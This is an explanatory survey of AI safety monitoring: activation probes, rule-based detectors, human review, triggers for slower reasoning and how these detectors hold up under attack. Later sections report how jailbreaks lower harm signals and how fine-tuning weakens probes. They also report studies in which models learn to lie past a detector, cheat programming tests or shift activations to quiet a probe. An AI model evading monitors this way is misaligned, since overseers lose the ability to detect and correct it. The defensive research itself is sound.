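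A fallback also has to be visible to the user. For requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A hidden fallback is worse than a refusal in one respect, because the user may rely on a deliberately weakened answer.

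The arrangement has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and flagged offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can cause a switch. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallbacks themselves; otherwise the request just stops. These rules are for Fable 5 and 5.1. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the rules for the older versions don't establish which model receives its flagged requests.

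### Monitoring conduct

Some monitors look for misconduct by the model itself. In September 2026, Goodfire presented the reward-hacking monitors it sells, which use internal signals like the one in its earlier work. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) proposes reading a fine-tuned model's activations as it writes, because its final output may not reveal the hack.

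If an agent passes a programming test by tampering with it, the second checker can often be a program that confirms this from the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that probes contribute little in such cases because the hacks that emerge in training tend to be low-effort and obvious. Hidden hacks, where a probe would help most, almost never appeared, so training had little chance to reward them. The experiment covers only hacks that can be verified from the output, so it doesn't rule out probes for tasks without a reliable test. But flags on those tasks are harder to confirm, and the second checker might have to be a stronger model or a person who reviews the agent's work.

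### Rules over several signals

A single probe score gives the second checker no reason for the alarm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead detect 23 separate concepts in a model's activations and combine them with rules. One rule for detecting tax scams requires two concepts:

making a threat AND taxation

An ordinary conversation about taxes doesn't set off the rule. When a rule fires, a reviewer can look up which concepts triggered it and at which tokens. The operator can choose to stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations, but the researchers tested only detection.

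On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in each of nine categories of misuse. It flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects. A classifier that used activations to recognise whole categories of misuse flagged 7% of them on average and 35% in the phishing category. Monitoring added less than 1% to the running time.

GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations used in most of these tests, as well as the training examples. On two other collections of harmless conversations, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other. The rules may explain some of these false flags. In the experiments, a concept usually counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated passages in a long conversation could together satisfy a rule. Refusing 8.8% of ordinary conversations would be unacceptable, but escalating them might be practical, since the probe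 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* escalates 5.5%.

### When a person should check

A person spending five minutes on each case would need almost 4,600 hours to review the 55,000 escalations per million exchanges, but only about 42 hours to review the 500 refusals. A person therefore makes more sense as a third checker, after an automated one has cleared most of the flags.

Delay matters as much as volume in deciding when to use human review. Someone in a live chat won't wait an hour for a reviewer, but an agent can often pause before it deletes a database or sends money, where a mistake may be impossible to reverse. Human review is most worthwhile when the action is serious, the delay is tolerable and the automated checkers disagree. The reviewer also needs context that the checkers lack, such as whether a security tester has permission to attack a system, because otherwise the reviewer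 is mostly guessing from the same text.

Reviewing exchanges afterward avoids the delay and can find patterns that no single one would reveal. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. It logs every time a person accesses the data. Even the possibility of human review led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions from Fable 5.

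### What a conflict score would change

All of these systems detect harmful content or conduct, and none detects internal conflict. The probe and the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* can disagree, but both estimate whether the exchange is harmful, and the classifier isn't part of the model that is replying. Anthropic compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions", but the system has no separate measure of whether Claude is about to act against them.

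If a conflict score were the first stage, the system would no longer escalate harmful requests that the model was going to refuse anyway. This would save very little in Anthropic's system, which the company says adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The saving would matter more if each flag led to a long second round of reasoning or a human review.

The final score would also have to change. Weighting the two logits by 0.55 and 0.45 makes sense because both estimate the same thing. A conflict score and a text classifier's harm score estimate different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. It would be better to use the conflict score only to select which cases to escalate, and the second checker to determine what to do with them. The checker would only have to assess whether the reply was acceptable, not whether a conflict had occurred, which it couldn't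 determine from the text.

The second checker could also review cases with the opposite conflict, where the model is about to refuse a request that it represents as harmless. The checker could approve the request and have the model try again. A harmful-content detector can't find these cases, because it can only add refusals to the ones the model already makes.

Since a conflict score misses harm that the model doesn't represent, it would have to run alongside the existing first stage, with a flag from either one leading to escalation. GAVEL's rules could already express the combination, since they allow NOT as well as AND:

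escalate if harmful content OR (harm recognised AND NOT refusing)

None of GAVEL's 23 concepts covers recognising harm or refusing, so someone would first have to build and test detectors for both. The second half of the rule would be worth including only if it caught harmful replies that the first half missed. The harmful-content detector might already catch most of them, because it can use the same harm signal.

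## Starting slower reasoning, and whether it helps

A flag can make the model reason for longer before it answers, instead of sending the case to another checker. This might be enough if the model already represents the harm but isn't acting on it. Developers have built several triggers for extra reasoning, but the ones described here appear to use text or token probabilities rather than activations.

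### A marker that opens a safety analysis

In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested whether reasoning models could recognise the risk in attacks that had already worked. They showed a model the original request and the chain of thought that had led to a harmful answer, then asked whether that reasoning had considered safety enough. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B identified the risk in 82% of cases from AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but in only 45% from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-8B had the highest reported rate, 100%, on a set where only one attack had worked. This first test included no harmless requests, so it could not show whether a model asked to look for problems would also find them there.

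The researchers then trained models to do the review unprompted, a method they call Safe Trigger. Between its reasoning and its answer, the model writes a marker that opens a short safety analysis. The analysis covers whether the request is risky and whether the reasoning dealt with the risk, then gives guidance for the answer. The training set had 10,000 general requests, 10,000 harmful ones and 10,000 jailbreaks. Only the harmful and jailbreak examples contained the analysis, so the model had to learn when to write it. A second stage used DPO on the model's own responses to jailbreaks, ranking safe answers that included the analysis highest.

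The results in the table are averages over four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of careful safety reasoning, and SafePath trains the model to begin its reasoning with a short safety phrase.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.2% | 27.2% | 3.5% |
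| STAR-1 | 10.3% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| SafePath | 10.7% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Safe Trigger, first stage | 5.7% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Safe Trigger, both stages | 3.6% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

The averages combine very different results. On WildJailbreak, the share of unsafe answers fell from 32% to 1% for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 35% to 27% for Qwen3-32B.

The marker appeared in nearly all responses to harmful and jailbreak requests and almost never in general tasks, which is the selectivity a trigger needs. It occasionally appeared when a harmless request sounded dangerous, and the model usually went on to answer. But after both stages of training, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still answered about 18% of WildJailbreak prompts unsafely. Since the marker was almost always present, the model must often have written the analysis and still given a harmful answer.

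The analysis added little text. After both stages of training, responses to harmful requests were only slightly longer than the original model's, and responses to jailbreaks were shorter. Miao and colleagues explain that the original model often engaged with the attacker's story and wrote more than necessary. They compared only safe responses because these tend to be shorter than detailed harmful ones.

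These experiments don't separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of the training. Safe Trigger used at least 30 times as many examples as STAR-1, which could account for some of its advantage. A direct test would be to stop the trained model from writing the marker and check whether it becomes less safe.

Safe Trigger also doesn't measure activations. Some internal signal presumably leads the model to write the marker, but no outside system reads that signal. If a jailbreak keeps the model from writing the marker, nothing else starts the analysis.

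### Cues for an outside monitor

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B to write cues that an outside monitor can act on. One cue introduces the model's current best answer, given at the start of its reasoning and again whenever it changes. Two others signal whether the model will continue reasoning or stop. To create training examples, the researchers cut off chains of thought after every step and made the model answer immediately. They inserted each answer into the chain wherever it differed from the previous one.

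The cues can also be used to prolong reasoning. When the model writes the stop cue, a monitor can replace it with the continue cue, without access to the model's internals. How often this works varies by task. Qwen kept reasoning after 97% of inserted continue cues in a grid game, but after only 31% in competition mathematics.

The points where a model changes its answer were good moments to intervene. The researchers trained a monitor to decide when the model should stop reasoning. Training failed when the monitor had to decide after every step, but worked when it decided only after the model changed its answer. A conflict detector could take readings only at these points instead of at every token, which would give it fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

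### Hesitation and overconfidence

*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers to divide work between a small reasoning model and a large one. The large model writes the first 20 steps, and then the small one takes over. The large model returns for a single step when the small model has used words such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" in three consecutive steps, which suggests that it is stuck. It also returns when the small model seems overconfident, meaning that more than 85% of the tokens in a step had a probability above about 95%. The system uses text and output probabilities, but not activations.

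The hesitation trigger fired on fewer than 5% of steps in problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Removing the large model's help at those points lowered accuracy from 29.6% to 23.3%.

The evidence that overconfidence signals an error is weaker than it looks because it compares whole reasoning traces with single steps. Of 93 traces with clear mistakes, 94.6% contained an overconfident step, while 38.1% of all steps were overconfident. If steps were overconfident independently at that rate, a ten-step trace would have a 99% chance of containing at least one. Accuracy fell when the researchers turned off the overconfidence trigger, but the trigger had been calling the large model on about a quarter of all steps, and calling it on a random quarter might also have helped.

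Hesitation words would be a poor trigger for slower reasoning about safety. Ri and colleagues found that written doubt often appears after the outcome is settled, and a model that complies immediately may not write any.

### Routing conversations to a reasoning model

OpenAI has used a trigger of this kind in a consumer product. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A router would make the switch based on "conversation context", which suggests that it used text. The announcement doesn't mention activations.

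Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router worked on single messages, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Some subscribers still objected. One complained of "silent overrides", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. It was also unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch, as heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out.

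By October, OpenAI had partly reversed the plan. If a user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, sensitive conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, so that help arrived sooner, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI had also retrained its default model for these conversations, which reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). A quick reply from a model with the right training may help someone in distress more than a slower reply.

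More recent changes also rely little on slower replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The post doesn't mention the router, and neither do OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from late September to the end of October 2026, so the 2025 arrangement may no longer be in use.

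### A loop triggered by conflict

Researchers have published most of the parts for a loop that starts with activations. Kramár and colleagues describe how probes developed from a diagnostic technique into active safety monitors, which often detect problems earlier than text classifiers do. Safe Trigger provides a form of safety analysis, and Li and colleagues show how to follow a safety direction through each step of the reasoning. The pseudocode below is an untested combination of these parts with the conflict score described earlier, which is the smaller of the harmfulness reading and the negative of the refusal reading.

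```
harm, refusal = read activations at the end of the prompt
rounds = 0

while min(harm, -refusal) > threshold:
    if rounds == 2:
        escalate to an independent checker and stop
    pause the reply
    have the model write a safety analysis
    harm, refusal = read activations again
    rounds = rounds + 1

if rounds == 0:
    let the model answer or refuse as usual
else if refusal > 0:
    refuse
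else:
    escalate to an independent checker, which may approve an answer
```

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a request starts with a harmfulness reading of 2.1 and a refusal reading of −0.8. The conflict score is 0.8, so the loop pauses the reply. If the analysis leaves harmfulness at 2.0 and raises refusal to 1.5, the score falls to −1.5 and the model refuses.

The analysis could instead lower harmfulness to 0.2 and leave refusal at −0.9. The score would then be 0.2, so the conflict would appear to be resolved and the model ready to answer. The analysis might have found a good reason to help, such as evidence that a security tester has permission, or it might have led the model to abandon a sound judgement. The readings are the same in both cases, so the loop requires an independent check before the model answers.

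The second reading also needs its own calibration. A safety analysis discusses harm, so it may raise the harmfulness reading even when the request is harmless. Li and colleagues recorded activations for their inserted reasoning steps by running the text through the model. Developers could add safety analyses to harmless requests, run them through the model in the same way, and use the resulting readings as a baseline.

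No published system appears to both compute a conflict score from activations and use it to trigger slower reasoning. The closest in structure may be LR-Guard, a separate guard model that weighs a safe and an unsafe interpretation of every prompt. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained it to imitate a teacher model that writes out the strongest harmless interpretation, the strongest harmful one and a comparison. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 learned tokens added to the prompt, eight for each interpretation and 16 for the comparison, and processes them all in one pass. Training pushes the activations at these tokens towards the teacher's. A second component can turn these activations into readable reasoning if someone wants to inspect a decision.

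LR-Guard ran 19.4 times as fast as its teacher when handling one prompt at a time. It also had a higher F1 score in six of nine combinations of training and test data, so the teacher gained little accuracy from writing out its reasoning. But LR-Guard lacks two parts of the loop. It has no trigger, because it does the same work for every prompt, and it compares two interpretations of the request rather than two signals inside the model that will answer it.

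### What the loop would cost

If a share r of cases starts extra reasoning and each of those cases uses k times the normal computation, then:

average cost = 1 + r(k − 1)

Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If a conflict trigger fired equally often and each flagged case used ten times the normal computation, the average per request would be 1 + 0.055 × 9, or about 1.5 times normal. Reasoning at that length about every request would use ten times the normal computation. If half the flagged cases needed a second round of the same length, the average would rise to about 1.7 times normal.

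A less selective trigger would quickly lose this advantage. *TrigReason* called its large model for 39% of steps at its main setting. A conflict trigger that fired on 39% of requests would raise average compute to 4.5 times normal. Keeping the extra compute below 10% would limit the trigger to about 1.1% of requests.

The length of the analysis matters just as much. If a short analysis in the style of Safe Trigger added 20% to the computation for a response, using it on 5.5% of cases would raise average computation by only about 1%. Some users would still wait much longer than the average suggests. With ten times the computation, a reply that normally takes three seconds might take 30. If real conflicts are rare, most of the people waiting will have asked something harmless.

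### Whether more reasoning helps

OpenAI made much of the early case for deliberation. In 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about a written safety policy. In 2025 it reported that reasoning models trained this way applied its safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. In separate experiments, OpenAI researchers gave o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for each answer and found that many attacks succeeded less often, with some exceptions.

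Deliberative alignment changes what a model learns as well as how it reasons, so its success doesn't show that more reasoning would help a model without that training. Later results are mixed. Jiang and colleagues, cited by Miao and colleagues, found that removing a reasoning model's chain of thought could make it safer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long reasoning can weaken a model's refusal signal.

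More reasoning may also leave the answer unchanged. When Cui and colleagues forced their models to keep working on mathematics problems, Qwen never changed its answer, and GLM did so only 16% of the time. The models abandoned a correct answer in fewer than 3% of cases, so the extra reasoning did little harm, but it mostly just used computation. The models had been ready to stop on these problems, so the result may not apply when two signals still conflict.

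*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support longer reasoning. The study gave 47 models that read images 4,410 questions based on the Stroop task and similar tests, using images such as a tennis racket labeled "skateboard". On the simpler tasks, average accuracy was 85.2% when the cues agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. On the standard Stroop-type tasks, this gap was wide in small models and nearly disappeared in large ones.

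Wang and colleagues use "computation" to mean the number of parameters. They compare model size with the time people need to overcome a conflict, but they didn't give any model longer to think about the same question. Their result is therefore better evidence for switching to a larger model when there is a conflict than for giving the same model more time.

Escalating hard conflicts to a larger model doesn't guarantee correct answers. On harder tasks that combined two conflicts, small models performed at chance, while large models did better than chance when the cues agreed and worse than chance when they conflicted. The large models had apparently become good enough at the task for the misleading cue to affect them, but not enough to overcome it.

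Extra reasoning can also make a bad answer look better. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning towards an answer the model was already likely to give, for instance because the prompt hinted at it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes can predict motivated reasoning from activations before the model writes any of its chain of thought. Probes applied to the activations after the reasoning also detected it better than GPT-5 nano, which read only the text. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger one might have done better.

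A justification may even remove the signal that a conflict detector relies on. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that gave hostile answers, one of which also justified them. A probe for harmful intent clearly distinguished the model that only gave hostile answers from an ordinary model, but it did not clearly distinguish the model that also justified them. The researchers then supplied the hostile answers and a justification themselves, and concluded that the effect came from the justifying text, not from how the model generated it. The activations for that text lacked the signs of internal conflict that the probes needed.

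This is a serious problem for the loop, because each round lets the model write more text that could lower the conflict score without making the answer safer. The two studies of rationalisation are compatible because the first used probes trained to recognise motivated reasoning, while the second used probes that relied on a conflict the justification had removed. A loop might therefore need a probe for motivated reasoning as well as those for harmfulness and refusal.

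Reasoning can also get stuck, as it did in GPT-OSS-120B when researchers turned up the model's mismatch signal. More of the same reasoning is then unlikely to help. In *TrigReason*, one step from a larger model recovered most of the accuracy lost to unproductive loops, and using two or three steps added little more. This supports limiting the conflict loop to a few rounds, then switching to a different checker.

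The strongest evidence for deliberation comes from Safe Trigger, where the model reviews a specific question just before it answers. Forcing a model to continue its earlier reasoning adds no new question. This difference suggests that developers should decide what the extra reasoning covers before deciding how long it should be. They should also compare the extra reasoning with training the model to answer better, as OpenAI did with its default model.

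### When to add an independent check

In one of Cui and colleagues' experiments, an outside check helped far more than the model's own reasoning. In their grid game, Hazardworld, the model must reach a series of objects while obeying a rule such as staying away from lava. Qwen succeeded in 46% of games, both before and after it learned to write the cues. Cui and colleagues then added a program that checked each action the model considered against rules derived from earlier games. If the model's final choice was unsafe, the program substituted the latest safe action from the model's reasoning or had the model do nothing. With this program, Qwen succeeded in 96% of games.

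More than 80% of the chains of thought that ended in an unsafe action had included a safe one earlier. Longer reasoning wouldn't necessarily have led the model back to the safe action, whereas the program could recover it immediately. But the program had the advantage of almost perfect rules, which people can write for a small game but not for most requests to a chatbot.

A language model is a more flexible checker but can be much less reliable. In the same game, a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to label actions as safe or unsafe never scored above 66% F1, compared with 99.5% for the program. The model had to answer without reasoning, so a stronger checker would probably do better.

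Unfinished reasoning is especially hard to judge. Zhao, Peng and colleagues had QwQ-32B score reasoning steps in mathematics problems and reject the low-scoring ones. It rejected 56.8% of the steps from a much smaller model, but also 53.4% of its own. When four large models scored the same reasoning, their average scores ranged from 1.87 to 8.93 on a scale from 0 to 9. A second checker should therefore judge the finished answer or the proposed action rather than each reasoning step.

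Withholding the reasoning from the checker at first may also help. When Cui and colleagues' monitor could read the full chain of thought in mathematics problems, it learned to stop the model just before the model would have stopped anyway. When it saw only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, it had to learn other signs that the reasoning was no longer productive. In a safety check, there is also a risk that a justification that led the model to its answer would lead the checker to accept it. The checker could judge the request and proposed answer first, then read the reasoning for any context it had missed.

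An independent check is most important when a flagged case ends in an answer, because rationalisation is most harmful there. It also matters before an action that would be hard to reverse, or when the model reaches the cap with the conflict unresolved. If the extra reasoning ends in a refusal, the main risk is over-refusal, and occasional reviews of those cases may be enough. When the conflict is between two factual answers, such as when a model keeps switching between 24 and 48, the best check is often something outside the model's own reasoning, like a calculator or a reliable source.

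If a checker has to approve every flagged answer anyway, extra reasoning is worth doing only if it improves the answers or correctly replaces some of them with refusals before they reach the checker. Developers could test this by sending half the flagged cases straight to the checker and the other half through the extra reasoning first, then comparing how many harmful answers and mistaken refusals remain in each half.

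## Resistance to jailbreaks, fine-tuning and training pressure

A conflict detector that works on ordinary requests may fail under jailbreaks, fine-tuning or training pressure. Users can craft prompts that change its readings, but they control only the text, while training can also change how the model represents that text. People with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it, which may move the directions the detector's probes rely on. If developers reward the model for not setting off the detector, it may learn to avoid setting it off without behaving any better.

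### Which jailbreaks lower the harm signal

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. Their main analysis covers four older chat models on which jailbreaks often succeed. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them that kept most of the wording. They then measured how closely the activation at the end of the instruction aligned with this direction, with and without a jailbreak.

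Successful jailbreaks usually lowered the harm signal. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Prompts with distracting extra material and prompts that asked for a poem lowered the signal most, but a bigger drop didn't mean a more effective jailbreak. In Vicuna 13B, the poem prompts worked on 33% of requests, while a persona prompt called AIM worked on 97%. The drops were smaller in all the models except MPT 7B when the direction was computed from every token of the request instead of only the last one.

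To test whether the lower harmfulness signal helps jailbreaks succeed, the researchers averaged the change in activations that each type of jailbreak causes. They then subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed jailbreaks of the same and other types that had previously worked. In Vicuna 13B, only about 2% still worked. When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from the vector before subtracting it, 48% still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 66% working, so most of the original vector's effect beyond general disruption came from its harmfulness component. In MPT 7B, removing that component made almost no difference, so jailbreaks of that model probably rely mainly on something else.

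Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness but not refusal. Chua and colleagues measured both harmfulness and refusal before the reply began, and found a different pattern for each of three attacks. The table adds attacks that interfere only with the start of the reply, and shows how the attacks would affect a conflict score taken at the end of the prompt.

| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal | Conflict score |
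|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | Raises an alarm |
| Reworded request | Low | High | Looks like over-refusal |
| Request hidden in code | Low | Low | Looks like an ordinary request |
| Interference with the reply only | High | High | Looks like a request the model will refuse |

A conflict score can detect attacks that reduce the model's refusal signal while its harmfulness signal stays high, but not attacks that reduce the harmfulness signal. The reworded requests are especially hard to handle because they produce the pattern expected when a model wrongly refuses something harmless. A system that responded to that pattern by encouraging the model to answer, without an independent check, would help the attacker.

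The type of jailbreak doesn't fully determine how the harmfulness reading changes. Persona prompts lowered it in most of Ball and colleagues' models but left it high in Chua and colleagues' experiment. The models differ, and the two results are compatible, because a reading can fall below that of a plain harmful request and still be well above that of a harmless one. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that harm-related features behaved differently across models under successful jailbreaks. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of each kind of attack on their own model.

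Attacks on the reply don't change readings taken from the prompt, because a transformer computes the prompt's activations without using later tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied an attack of this kind that cut a small Qwen model's refusals from 100% to 3%. A probe on the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model now answered and 0.055 to harmless ones, so a harmful-content detector could catch the harmful requests. But a refusal reading at the end of the prompt would also be unchanged, so a conflict detector would have to measure refusal again after the reply began.

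For attacks that lower the harm signal, *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) proposes looking for safety features that the jailbreak has suppressed. It scores each feature by how closely it aligns with the activation, how strongly it is suppressed and how important it is for safety. This could recover evidence of harm that an ordinary reading misses.

### Whether the signal survives fine-tuning

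Fine-tuning often weakens refusal more than recognition of harm, as Zhao and colleagues found when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples also made the model comply more often with harmful requests, although its activations still clearly separated these requests from harmless ones.

The harm information can survive while a particular probe stops reading it well. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that five models would open with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. It also rotated directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests lies entirely along the new direction, the old direction captures only this fraction of it:

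cos(54.4°) ≈ 0.58

A gap of 2 between the average readings would therefore shrink to about 1.2, which could put many harmful requests below an alarm's threshold. With the paper's defence, the average rotation was 20.4 degrees, which would preserve about 94% of the gap.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often updates cause this kind of failure. Duan trained probes on two open models, then updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

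Across all the updates, 36% of tests on harmfulness probes showed such a drop, compared with 8% for probes that Duan calls "refusal-compliance" monitors. But those monitors distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, so their stability doesn't show that a refusal reading would also be stable. The two halves of a conflict score could also drift by different amounts, which would change the score even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

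These results matter most to companies that host fine-tuned models and to auditors who inspect them, because someone who runs a downloaded model can remove the monitor. The fine-tuning in these studies wasn't designed to hide the signal, so the studies don't show that the signal would survive a deliberate attempt to hide it.

### Rewarding a model for a quiet monitor

Training can lower a linear probe's score by making the model behave better, but it can also lower the score by changing activations along the one direction the probe measures, without removing the causes of the bad behaviour.

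The toy request with activation (4, 2, 7) scored 2.0 along the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). If training changes the activation to (2.4, 3.2, 7), the score falls to 0. The reply may still stay the same, because later layers may choose it mainly from the third number, or training may adjust those layers to compensate for the shift. The monitor's reward is the same whether or not the reply changes, so it can't favour the solution its builders wanted.

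A conflict alarm requires a high harmfulness reading and a low refusal reading, so training that raised the refusal reading would silence it even if the model still complied. A harmfulness detector alone wouldn't have this weakness.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both better behaviour and evasion with the same basic method. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been removed and a Mistral model without safety training. They scored each token of the model's own replies with a harmfulness probe and trained the model to reduce this penalty:

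penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's score, which is positive for text the probe classifies as harmful. The penalty is zero when z is −1 or lower. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the replies still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmfulness fell substantially with little loss of general ability. The same approach raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

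Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness in the models trained with updated probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. But the main test used labelled examples from an existing dataset. It therefore shows that the models still represented harmful text differently from harmless text, but is weaker evidence that a probe would catch harmful replies the models wrote themselves.

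The improved models rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other replies were disrupted text. This would be a problem for a conflict detector, because a model that avoids harm without refusing could show high harmfulness and low refusal but still give a safe reply. The detector would have to learn that these cases are harmless or send them to a checker that reads the reply.

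Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector to help label training data. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies and the model can't predict which ones, then:

expected reward for lying = 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying should no longer increase a model's reward on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Yet models that learned by trying out their own responses still gave mostly deceptive answers unless the detector caught more than about 70% of lies. They had evidently learned to produce lies that the detector missed. Models were honest more often with a sensitive detector or a strong penalty for departing from the original model. Training with DPO, which uses fixed pairs of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic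 detection rates.

Predictable mistakes also explain results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on programming tasks where it could cheat by interfering with the tests. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random mistakes matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher initial accuracy, because random mistakes gave the model no pattern to learn. High accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well a real monitor would work during training.

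In the same study, a probe trained on examples of this particular form of cheating largely prevented it. But in training runs with a new random order of tasks, the model's activations still moved away from what the probe could detect. Developers who check only behaviour may therefore miss a weakened probe signal, because the model can still behave well.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or retracting false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained couldn't earn rewards merely by changing its own activations. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The rest depended on detecting claims and inserting corrections.

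After training, the reward probes selected corrections about as well using the trained model's activations as using the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change this. A frozen copy also does not protect against text that its probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations too, and models still learned to lie undetected.

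### Inputs that trigger needless deliberation

An attacker may want to trigger the extra reasoning rather than avoid it. *OverThink* (2025) shows that inputs with no harmful request can make reasoning models waste tokens and cost more to run. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reviews further evidence that attackers can inflate a model's computing costs. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that text that seems to require careful reasoning can delay robots.

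A conflict trigger could make these attacks more expensive for the operator. In the earlier example, a trigger that fired on 5.5% of requests raised average computation to about 1.5 times normal. If an attacker supplied 10% of all requests and all of them set off the trigger, it would fire on almost 15% of requests and raise average computation to about 2.3 times normal. A limit on each user's extra reasoning would reduce the added computation, although an attacker could use several accounts.

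False triggers can also interrupt useful work. Alarming language in a document could make an agent pause or refuse even when the user's request is harmless. A conflict trigger should ignore text that raises the harmfulness and refusal signals together. But a harmless security question may raise only the harmfulness signal and set off the trigger, especially if the model is rightly willing to answer.

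Ordinary language can mislead a detector even without an attack. Kwon's probe flagged 12% of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Training it on a wider range of harmful prompts helped it catch more of them but raised this false-alarm rate to 64%. Broader training data therefore won't necessarily make a detector harder to mislead. Developers need to include harmless text with similar wording and measure how often it sets off the trigger.

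### What the remedies can do

Probing the reply as well as the prompt helps because a prompt probe still works when something interferes with the reply, and a reply probe can detect some of the harm that a prompt concealed. But reply probes may need more maintenance. In 12 of Duan's comparisons, their AUROC fell by 0.082 after an update, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes.

Combining detectors helps only if an input that evades one is unlikely to evade the others. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy on cheating fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so at least two thirds of the loss carried over to the other judges. A text judge and an activation probe may share fewer weaknesses, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. But that system's success against paid attackers doesn't show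 how robust a conflict score would be.

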